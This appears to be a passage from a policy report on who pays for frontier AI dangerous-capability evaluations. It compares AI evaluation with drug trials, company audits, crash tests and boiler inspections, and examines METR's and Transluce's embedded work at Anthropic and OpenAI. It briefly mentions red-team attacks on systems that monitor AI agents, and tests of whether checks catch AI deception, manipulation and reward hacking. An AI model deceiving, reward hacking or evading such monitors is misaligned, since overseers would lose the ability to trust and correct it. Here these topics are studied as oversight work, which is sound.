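Ordinary measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomised patients, concealed the assignments from the people enrolling patients, followed patients up or avoided selective reporting. Industry studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. A reader who checked each industry study against a standard quality checklist might therefore find little wrong with it and still get too favourable a picture of the product.

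One innocent explanation is that companies fund trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

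Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer was involved. This was 49% of a drug's average advantage over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial. Companies also tended to test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, but comparing trials of the same pair of treatments removes both effects.

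Most of the remaining difference seems to come from unpublished trials. Oostrom found 163 relevant antidepressant trials in a US registry for 2006 to 2010, but had results for only 23% of them. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones Oostrom could see, including them would, by a rough estimate, remove between half and nine-tenths of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many were missing. Differences in trial design that Oostrom could measure explained only about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error was wide and companies may have made other choices that nobody recorded.

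If the bias comes mainly from withholding unfavorable results, registering trials before they start should reduce it. Major medical journals began to require registration in 2005. The sponsorship effect shrank afterwards, and it was smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other rules and norms were changing at the same time, so registration may not be the only cause. Registration also does not guarantee publication. A US law requires companies to report many results, but Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half complied, and as of 2020 regulators had never issued a fine.

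Newer reviews suggest that a sponsor's control over a trial matters more than its money. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies covering 2,725 trials. It reports a ratio, where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit of treatment. The overall ratio was 0.95, which is compatible with commercial funding having no effect. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that looked only at the source of the money, but 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%, in studies that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial.

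That split was planned in advance, but it rests on only eight studies, and the researchers ask for confirmation. A separate, larger project has gathered data on 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, uses about a fifth of those trials and reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding, so commercial funding may matter after all.

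Famous trials give an especially one-sided impression. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92.1% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with about 80% of those with mixed funding. Researchers probably cite successful treatments more often, so these figures are weak evidence about trials in general.

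The drug evidence may understate the problem for AI. A badly run drug trial tends to miss a real benefit, which hurts the sponsor, whereas a badly run dangerous-capability evaluation tends to miss a real danger, which usually helps the developer. A drug company therefore has a reason to pay for a sensitive test, and an AI developer may not. Regulators also review trial data before they allow a drug onto the market, so weak evidence can lead them to reject it.

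### Company audits

Public companies must pay an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts each year. An auditor that also sells the company other services has more to lose by upsetting it. The usual example is Enron, a US energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

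Andersen's audit of Enron failed badly, but the case doesn't show that the consulting fees Enron paid Andersen caused the failure. The audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep the client, and many other companies bought consulting from their auditors without collapsing.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients several other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors can still give tax advice if the company's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it first. The Act also moved the power to hire the auditor from management to this committee, and it created a separate body to inspect audit firms.

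DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, published evidence that consulting fees did little harm to auditors' independence. Auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive the next year. Companies have good reason to dislike these warnings, which can frighten lenders and investors. Audit fees and total fees made no difference either. DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than they valued the extra income.

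*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* reports a similar result for manufacturers in financial trouble. Consulting fees were not significantly linked to the auditor's opinion, and companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning. Presumably a troubled company takes more work to audit, so the higher fee may reflect its problems.

The main objection is that these tests may be too weak to detect the harm. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises this possibility about going-concern opinions and the other usual measures of audit quality. Suppose auditors would normally issue going-concern warnings for 10% of struggling clients, and consulting fees reduce this to 8%. A study comparing 500 struggling clients who don't pay such fees with 500 who do would find about 50 warnings in the first group and 40 in the second, a difference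 that could easily be due to chance. The fees could also lead an auditor to investigate less thoroughly without changing how often it issues this warning.

These studies also cannot show whether companies should pay their own auditors, because all the companies in them did. They compare clients that paid more with those that paid less. For AI, they are most relevant to whether an evaluator should also sell safety advice to a developer. Banning such sales would cost little and remove an obvious conflict of interest, but the audit evidence gives little reason to think it would greatly improve the reports. The deterrents that DeFond and colleagues credit are also weaker in AI, where an outsider who relied on a bad evaluation would often struggle to prove that it caused a loss.

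### Crash tests paid for by insurers

Many US car buyers consult ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that crashes cars and publishes the results. Insurers and their trade associations pay for all of its work, according to IIHS's *Member groups*. Carmakers do not choose whether to take part. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that for crash tests at its own facility, IIHS buys cars from dealers as an ordinary customer would. If a carmaker asks for an extra test, the carmaker reimburses IIHS for the car.

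Insurers benefit because safer cars should lead to fewer and smaller claims. They also avoid much of the free-rider problem by paying together. IIHS's *Who we are* says that the associations that founded the institute in 1959 represented 80% of the US car insurance market. If a $10 million testing programme prevents $100 million in claims, an insurer with 5% of the market saves only $5 million, so it would not pay for the programme alone. Insurers with 80% of the market together save $80 million, so they gain $70 million after paying for the programme, even if the rest pay nothing. Competition may eventually force them to pass some of the savings on to drivers.

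The institute began publishing crash ratings in 1995. About half of the cars in its first test, a frontal crash, earned one of the two lowest ratings, "marginal" or "poor". Nearly all have earned "good" in that test since the 2013 model year. Ratings in other tests have improved similarly, and the institute has introduced harder tests as carmakers caught up.

IIHS credits its tests with encouraging safer designs. That seems likely, but the ratings alone do not prove it. The federal government had been running its own crash tests since the late 1970s, and technology and safety rules improved over the same period. Carmakers can also design for the test. After they had spent several years improving driver protection in one kind of frontal crash, IIHS added a passenger-side version to encourage them to protect both sides.

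Insurers can check whether a safety feature works outside the laboratory. An affiliate of the institute collects data from insurers with over 85% of the US private car market. It found that cars with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, had 15% to 17% lower collision losses. More careful drivers may have chosen those cars, so the feature may not account for the whole difference. Still, IIHS can check its results against many real accidents, while AI evaluators have no comparable data on catastrophic harm.

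### Boiler inspections and TÜV

The German inspection companies known as TÜV show that an inspection can be useful even when the inspected business pays for it. In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* says that boiler owners in the region pooled their money and founded an inspection association a year later. Other regions copied it, and the state gave up its own inspections. The German broadcaster DW reports that after 1871, companies that joined an association could avoid government inspection, which gave them another reason to pay.

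Germany had 60,000 steam boilers and 18 explosions in 1879, according to a company history by TÜV Rheinland. Twenty years later it had 140,000 boilers and 14 explosions, so the rate fell from 3 explosions per 10,000 boilers to 1. TÜV Rheinland credits the inspections, but there was no comparison group. The associations that inspected the boilers also trained their operators, and better steel and construction probably helped.

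One advantage of those inspections was that owners had a direct interest in finding faults, because an exploding boiler could destroy their factories and kill their workers. The associations were also nonprofits, and their standards became fairly uniform after they formed a national umbrella organisation in 1873. Today the law requires regular inspection of boilers, lifts and other dangerous equipment. Since 2002 owners have been able to choose among competing inspection bodies, but the government must authorise each one.

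The arrangement looks weaker when other people bear most of the harm. DW reports that TÜV Rheinland approved breast implants that the French company PIP had filled with counterfeit silicone. TÜV Süd certified a hip replacement after checking only the manufacturer's documents, because that was all the contract covered. It had also certified the dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, that collapsed in 2019 and killed about 270 people.

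TÜV's notorious failures show that the public may learn little from a trusted name about what the inspector checked, although a few cases among millions of inspections cannot establish how often TÜV gets things wrong. Michael Adams, a Hamburg University professor who has studied the system, told DW that the inspectors need their own inspector, who would repeat checks at random and could withdraw licences. Gujarat's reform used similar repeat checks. AI evaluators should at least state in their reports whether they tested the model itself or only reviewed the developer's evidence.

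### How AI evaluation compares

The table compares these fields with the evaluation of frontier AI for dangerous capabilities.

| Field | Number of clients | Agreed standards | Measurable failures | Does the payer lose money when things go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Thousands of issuers, but few large arrangers of structured products | Broad rating scales, with each agency using its own methods | Defaults | Issuers lose little from an inflated rating, while investors can lose heavily |
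| Drug trials | Many manufacturers | Standard outcomes and regulatory review | Patient outcomes, though side effects can take years to appear | Partly, through lost sales and lawsuits |
| Company audits | Thousands of companies | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | Bankruptcies and corrected accounts | Shareholders do, but the managers may gain from a lenient audit |
| IIHS crash tests | None among the carmakers, since insurers pay | Fixed crash conditions | Injuries and insurance claims | Yes, insurers pay the claims |
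| Boiler inspections | Tens of thousands of boilers by 1879 | Technical rules for boilers | Explosions | Yes, the owner can lose the factory |
| Frontier AI | A few developers | Few, and tests soon become outdated | Many cyberattacks, but few or no catastrophes | The developer bears only part of the harm |

Having companies pay their own evaluators is more dangerous in AI than in ordinary auditing because AI evaluators have so few clients. An auditor with 1,000 equal clients loses 0.1% of its income if it offends one, but risks the other 99.9% if it gets a reputation for dishonesty. An AI evaluator with five equal clients loses 20% of its income if it offends one, and could lose the other four clients too if they also prefer a lenient evaluator.

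Standards may be the hardest thing to copy from these fields. It took almost two decades for virtually every car to earn a good rating in the first IIHS crash test, whereas an AI cyber test can become too easy within months. An auditor can compare a company's accounts with written rules, and a regulator can punish an auditor who ignored them, but there is no settled rule for how hard an AI evaluator must try to draw out a dangerous skill. Until one exists, a government that accredited evaluators, as Germany does with boiler inspectors, could check their staff and security but would struggle to judge whether a particular test was good enough.

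Catastrophic failures are also too rare to show which evaluators are good. If 50 AI models pass an evaluation and none causes a catastrophe, the risk could still be almost 6% per model, at the usual 95% confidence level. The evaluator would have a perfect record, but nobody could tell whether that was due to careful work or luck.

The most attractive feature of crash testing is that insurers, who lose money when cars crash, pay for it. AI does not yet have a close equivalent. Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to charge lower premiums to developers that have been evaluated, but they acknowledge that this is harder than in the car industry because the harm from AI could be systemic and global. Insurers also could not buy a model before its release the way IIHS buys a car from a dealer. They could test the model once it was on sale, but a developer that had released the weights could not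 recall every copy the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car.

Tests of cyberattack capability are probably the best ones for insurers to fund first. Insurers already pay claims for computer break-ins, so a test that predicted which models would make attacks more common could save them money within a year or two, and they could check its predictions against their claims. The damage from a severe AI-assisted biological attack would be too large for ordinary insurance. Governments would have to deal with most of it, so they are a more natural payer for the biological tests.

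## What published records and surveys show about who evaluates AI and who pays

It is often hard to find out who paid for an AI evaluation, though researchers can usually do so for bond ratings and drug trials. A developer may name an outside evaluator in a system card without saying who funds that evaluator, and the evaluator's own list of donors may be incomplete. Public records still show which evaluators and funders appear most often, but they are much less useful for working out whether the money affected the findings.

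### Tracing evaluations to their funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides the most direct evidence. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. There were 519 evaluations, or about seven per card. Developers ran 68% of them in-house, which leaves roughly 166 outside evaluations, a little over two per card.

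The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some get money from developers whose models they help to test. Developers also pay for their own staff's work, so they must have funded more than two thirds of the evaluations.

The outside evaluators' money comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. To illustrate, suppose 15 funders make 30 grants, and each grant is equally likely to come from any of them. The average funder makes two grants, but the one with the most will usually make four or five by chance. Chance would produce a funder with ten or more grants less than once in a thousand tries.

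Grants in almost any field would look more concentrated than chance predicts, though, because some funders are much richer than others and most specialise. Concentration matters in practice because several evaluators may depend on the same funder. Three evaluators might all find a model safe, but if one foundation provides most of their money, a change in its priorities could change what all three look for.

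### What a count leaves out

Counting evaluations gives equal weight to very different pieces of work, such as a survey and a whole set of research tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of tests that developers had reported, lists five evaluations in one entry on AI research skills: the hard part of a public coding benchmark, a data-cleaning task credited to METR, two internal sets of research tasks, and a survey about the model's use inside the company. The METR task also raises the question of who counts as the evaluator when an outside body writes a test and the developer runs it.

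Evaluations can differ greatly in cost. If a system card included nine automated cyber tests at $3,550 each and one laboratory trial at $1.9 million, the trial would be 10% of the evaluations but 98% of the spending. The 32% of evaluations that outsiders ran could therefore account for far more or far less than 32% of the spending.

A count also does not measure the quality of the evaluations. One evaluator may have had two months with a model and another two days, or one may have tested it without safeguards while the other had to work around them. The developer also decides what goes into its system card, so the count misses any outside evaluation it leaves out.

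### What undisclosed money hides

Even an evaluator that publishes a list of its funders may leave some out. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists only donations of $70,000 or more. Small gifts probably make little difference to Epoch AI, which received $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. But an evaluator with a $1 million budget could raise all of it from 15 donors who gave $69,000 each, and none would appear on a list with the same cut-off.

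Support can also come as free computing or a researcher's stipend. The funding statement in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluation results, lists a Google PhD fellowship for one researcher, German government funding for another, and free use of Google's AI chips through its TPU Research Cloud for a third. A list of grants to organisations would not include any of these.

Sometimes one organization pays for an evaluation that another wants. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, granted $200,000 to the nonprofit Apart Research for a six-month task force to test AI models' capacity for manipulation. The task force is working on behalf of the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Readers who saw only the Office's name on the results would probably assume that taxpayers had paid.

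Missing information can make funding look more or less concentrated than it is. Suppose one foundation provides $6 million, or 60%, of the $10 million that evaluators disclose. If they left out another $2 million from many small donors, the foundation's true share would be 50%. If that $2 million came from the same foundation through an intermediary, the share would be 67%. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* acknowledges that its map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It calls for a wider range of funders and for more transparency, which would be useful whether the disclosed figures overstate or understate concentration.

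### Whether evaluation reports disclose conflicts of interest

The reports rarely fill these gaps. *Audit Cards* examined 20 reports on frontier models, dated from October 2023 to February 2025. Some came from developers and some from outside evaluators, and many covered a model's general performance as well as its dangers. The paper scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered each of nine subjects, including the six below.

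| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| Scope of the evaluation | 1.25 |
| Method | 1.15 |
| Evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access to the model and other resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of evaluators | 0.15 |

Only three reports gave any details about how the developer chose its evaluators or about the evaluators' conflicts of interest or contracts. All three were developers' own papers, two from Google and one from Cohere, and the details were mostly about the people who provided human baselines. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes all scored zero on this subject.

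Those zeros do not mean that the outside evaluators were hiding something. It is public knowledge that taxpayers fund government institutes, and METR has stated elsewhere that it takes no payment from frontier developers for evaluations. But a reader who had only the report would not learn this, or whether the developer could have stopped its publication.

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. An evaluator could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the report and explaining why. The sample is also small and fairly old, ending well before September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators and Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture.

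The researchers also interviewed ten experts from companies, nonprofits and government bodies. Three indicated that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and earlier work. Another said report writers leave out details about evaluators because they lack time or think the technical details are enough to show quality. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies the researchers checked, eight covered disclosure of how developers select and pay evaluators, and only two covered the evaluators' access and resources.

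### The larger record on social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers many more reports, but on different subjects. It examines 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. It looks for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It excludes the reports that AISI, METR and Apollo Research produced with developers' cooperation, because those dealt with dangers such as biological weapons. The results therefore show what developers tend to examine and publish, but do not measure dangerous-capability evaluation.

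On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and outsiders' averaged 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found the reports. They searched for outside papers on each subject, so they included a paper on bias because it reported on bias. They included a developer's report because it described a model, and they scored it 0 on every subject it left out. A developer that matched the outsiders' detail on 29% of the subjects and left out the rest would also average 0.77. But omissions cannot explain the whole gap, because few developers' reports got the top score on any subject.

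Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at for-profit and nonprofit developers. One person at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another thought that companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. That reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown that they could do it. Developers gave the most consistent attention to sensitive content, which worries business customers. Ten people cannot represent the industry, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports. If developers treat dangerous capabilities the same way, they will pay most readily for tests that customers or regulators ask about.

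Outside evaluators mostly tested popular models, especially American ones, followed by Chinese ones. An obscure model that anyone can download may get very little attention, even if it is nearly as capable as the popular ones.

How long funding lasts also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looked at evaluation bodies in Africa, whose work also covers much more than dangerous capabilities. It found no public record of a body with its own computing, a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, all three together. Kenya's AI safety institute had the team and the mandate. Sunbird AI in Uganda and Lelapa AI in South Africa had produced good evaluations with project funding, but such funding is poorly suited to retesting models after updates or building expertise over time. A list of funders would not reveal this problem, because a donor that gives $1 million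 a year for five years looks much like one that pays for five unrelated projects.

### Whether money changed a finding

These records show that developers run most of the evaluations in their system cards, that the same few outside evaluators and funders appear repeatedly, and that reports seldom explain the financial terms. They do not show whether money changed any findings.

Comparing the results of evaluators with different funders would not settle whether funding affects results. Suppose developers funded half of the roughly 166 outside evaluations, and 80% of those were reassuring, compared with 70% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Even a larger one would be hard to interpret, because developer-funded evaluators might have tested safer models or less worrying capabilities.

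The AI equivalent of Oostrom's matched drug trials would be a pair of evaluations in which evaluators with different funders tested the same version of a model for the same capability, with similar time and access. Very few such pairs presumably exist. Researchers would also need to look outside system cards, because developers can leave worrying results out of them.

Funding can also affect which risks are tested in the first place. A funder with no interest in biology will not pay for a biology report, so it leaves no report to check for bias. If few biology evaluations are published, readers cannot tell from the count whether funders lacked interest or there were too few virologists.

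*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that developers' control over evaluations encourages leniency, but the precedent it cites is a failure in credit ratings. The argument is plausible, and the published evidence on AI neither confirms nor refutes it.

### What experts and the public support

Support for outside evaluation is much better documented than support for any particular way of paying for it. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from developers, universities, civil society and elsewhere to take a survey, and 51 replied (55.4%). They chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the sample does not represent AI researchers in general. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should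 do on a five-point scale. The term covered companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

All but one respondent (about 98%) agreed that these companies should have third-party model audits, and the same share supported dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, about 54% of those invited would still have been in favour.

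Respondents could agree easily, however, because they did not have to choose between practices or fit them into a budget. The average practice on the list had 85.2% support. Respondents were less keen on developers scrutinising each other, which averaged 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.8 for third-party audits. This is a reason not to have developers do the testing themselves under a pooled fund.

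Schuett and colleagues took the results as encouragement for developers to "commission third-party model audits", which would normally mean that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. But a respondent who wanted a government to choose the auditor could have agreed just as strongly that audits should happen, so the 98% agreement is not evidence of support for having developers pay.

In the later *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 respondents rated directions for research on AI reliability and security by importance and by how feasible progress was. Based on their answers, the paper recommended that funders pay for independent dangerous-capability evaluations within two years, as part of a group of projects costing less than $10 million. It described this work as underfunded for the risk involved. Even the whole $10 million would cover only about four evaluation budgets like the $2.4 million one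 in the opening section. The recommendation supports spending more, but it does not show that grants work better than fees or taxes.

Other recent surveys have covered independent verification organisations, which would be licensed to check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a 2026 survey for a Virginia state commission. Respondents thought these organisations would be most useful where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse", and rated combining them with other kinds of oversight at least as highly as using them alone.

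The American public also likes the idea. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring independent safety standards for AI developers even if the standards slowed development. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, based on national polling and focus groups, reports that 67% had a positive impression of IVOs and 70% considered them an important first step. Fathom promotes IVOs and defines them as independent and expert-led. People who like that description may change their minds if they learn that the developers pay the IVOs.

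No expert survey appears to have asked respondents to choose between ways of paying. Such a survey would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe the same $3 million evaluation to every respondent, randomly vary whether the developer, a pooled fund, a government or a foundation had paid for it, and ask how much the respondent would trust a reassuring result. The answers would show which arrangements experts trust, but finding out whether that trust is justified would still require experiments or pairs of comparable evaluations.

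## Evaluators funded by donations

Donations let an evaluator test a company's models without taking its money. METR, the nonprofit that is the source of several cost estimates in the opening section, has worked this way with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and since October 2026 some of its staff have had desks at Anthropic. But an evaluator funded by donations still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and its donors may have a stake in what it finds.

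### METR's origins and income

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the center, and it became a separate nonprofit under its present name that December. It had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people thought it was an auditor. METR rejected the label in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, writing that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. Unlike a financial auditor, who can normally insist on seeing a client's books, METR saw what the developers chose to show it.

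METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported a total of about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious funding.

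METR's list of other supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, staff of the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR also receives some government money from Britain and the EU. The list omits amounts, so readers cannot tell whether METR could manage without its largest donor. It also omits the names of the people who paid into the pooled funds.

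### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR refuses money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, cannot accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier developers. The phrase "at the direction of" rules out donations that an employee asks a charity to pass on. Because the rule as worded covers only employees, it would still allow donations from a developer's large outside investors and from people who recently resigned from the developer.

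For other ties, METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the test it uses. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This can catch ties that no list of forbidden relationships would include. But METR's own staff have to guess the outsider's reaction, and the forensic experts in the 2013 experiment were poor at recognising bias in people like themselves.

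METR does accept free tokens, in amounts it calls significant, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Some of this is unavoidable, because testing a model requires running it and nobody sells tokens for a model that is still secret. Tokens that help METR write its own software are closer to a donation, because METR could buy them at the public price. If an evaluator with a $15 million budget received $1.5 million worth of such tokens a year, losing them would hurt about as much as losing a donor who provided a tenth of its income. METR could remove most of the concern about this dependence by paying for the tokens it uses in general research, or by publishing what they would have cost.

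### Donor-funded staff inside developers

METR had sent people into developers' offices before the current arrangements. In March 2026 it reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

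The arrangement that Anthropic announced on October 15 goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team received "employee-like access". SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, which has a paid role, are also evaluating Anthropic's work.

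Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff are to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). These tests measure how a model behaves more than what it can do, but the same terms could govern a dangerous-capability evaluation.

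| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from the developer | None | None |
| Computing and workspace | Anthropic supplies free tokens, equipment and desks | OpenAI covers computing and supplies devices and desks |
| Level of access | Employee-like | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records |
| Developer's control over the work | Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's autumn assessment | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
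| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI has a sensible reason to approve the staff, since they will see secret material. Transluce lists security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the grounds for screening. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a capable critic. Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, and it could usefully report rejected staff in the same way.

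The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on a released model but missed half the deception in a stronger, unreleased one. The public report could include only the first finding. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over OpenAI, would get the complete version, but customers and legislators would not.

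Transluce's terms may not apply to the other three. METR refuses company money, and that policy should apply to its part of the pilot. Apollo sells commercial products, and Goodfire is a company with investors, so neither relies on donations as METR does.

### Whether unpaid evaluators contradict their hosts

METR's work at Anthropic gives some evidence on whether evaluators will contradict a company that gives them access but does not pay them. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. If each full-time person costs METR $500,000 a year, the labour cost roughly $260,000.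 Donors can afford many such studies, so Anthropic's consent was harder to get than the money.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. One input was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. That index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable assumptions. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

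Anthropic had published its own answer in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

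The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, and Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with it. But Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The review may have contributed to that decision, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it did.

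METR (2026) had been blunter in the spring, when it reviewed the February version of the same section and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about risk. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR published this original review alongside one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see the errors in the uncorrected report.

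Donor-funded evaluators do criticise their hosts in public, and Anthropic invited METR back after the spring review. Both times, though, METR agreed that the current danger was low. It has not yet had to tell a host that a finished model is too dangerous to release, which would harm the host far more than public criticism of a survey.

Anthropic may not have minded the autumn finding. Leicht argued that alarming evaluations can help a company by showing that its technology is powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That suggests that what they saw inside the company changed their minds, and it counts against the idea that they went looking for a dramatic result. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle a result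 that Anthropic badly wanted to avoid.

There is no comparison group either. A paid evaluator with the same access might have written the same reviews. The audit studies of consulting fees found that auditors often criticised clients who paid them well.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's autumn assessment. It had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

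Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa reports that METR did not endorse this reasoning and thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

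McCandlish's reason is fairly good. Instructions for speeding up AI research could make everyone less safe, and a rival would read the report closely. But the company decides what must stay secret, and it benefits from the secrecy. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report. A less confrontational option would be to give an unredacted copy to a government institute with suitable security. The institute could then publicly confirm that the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

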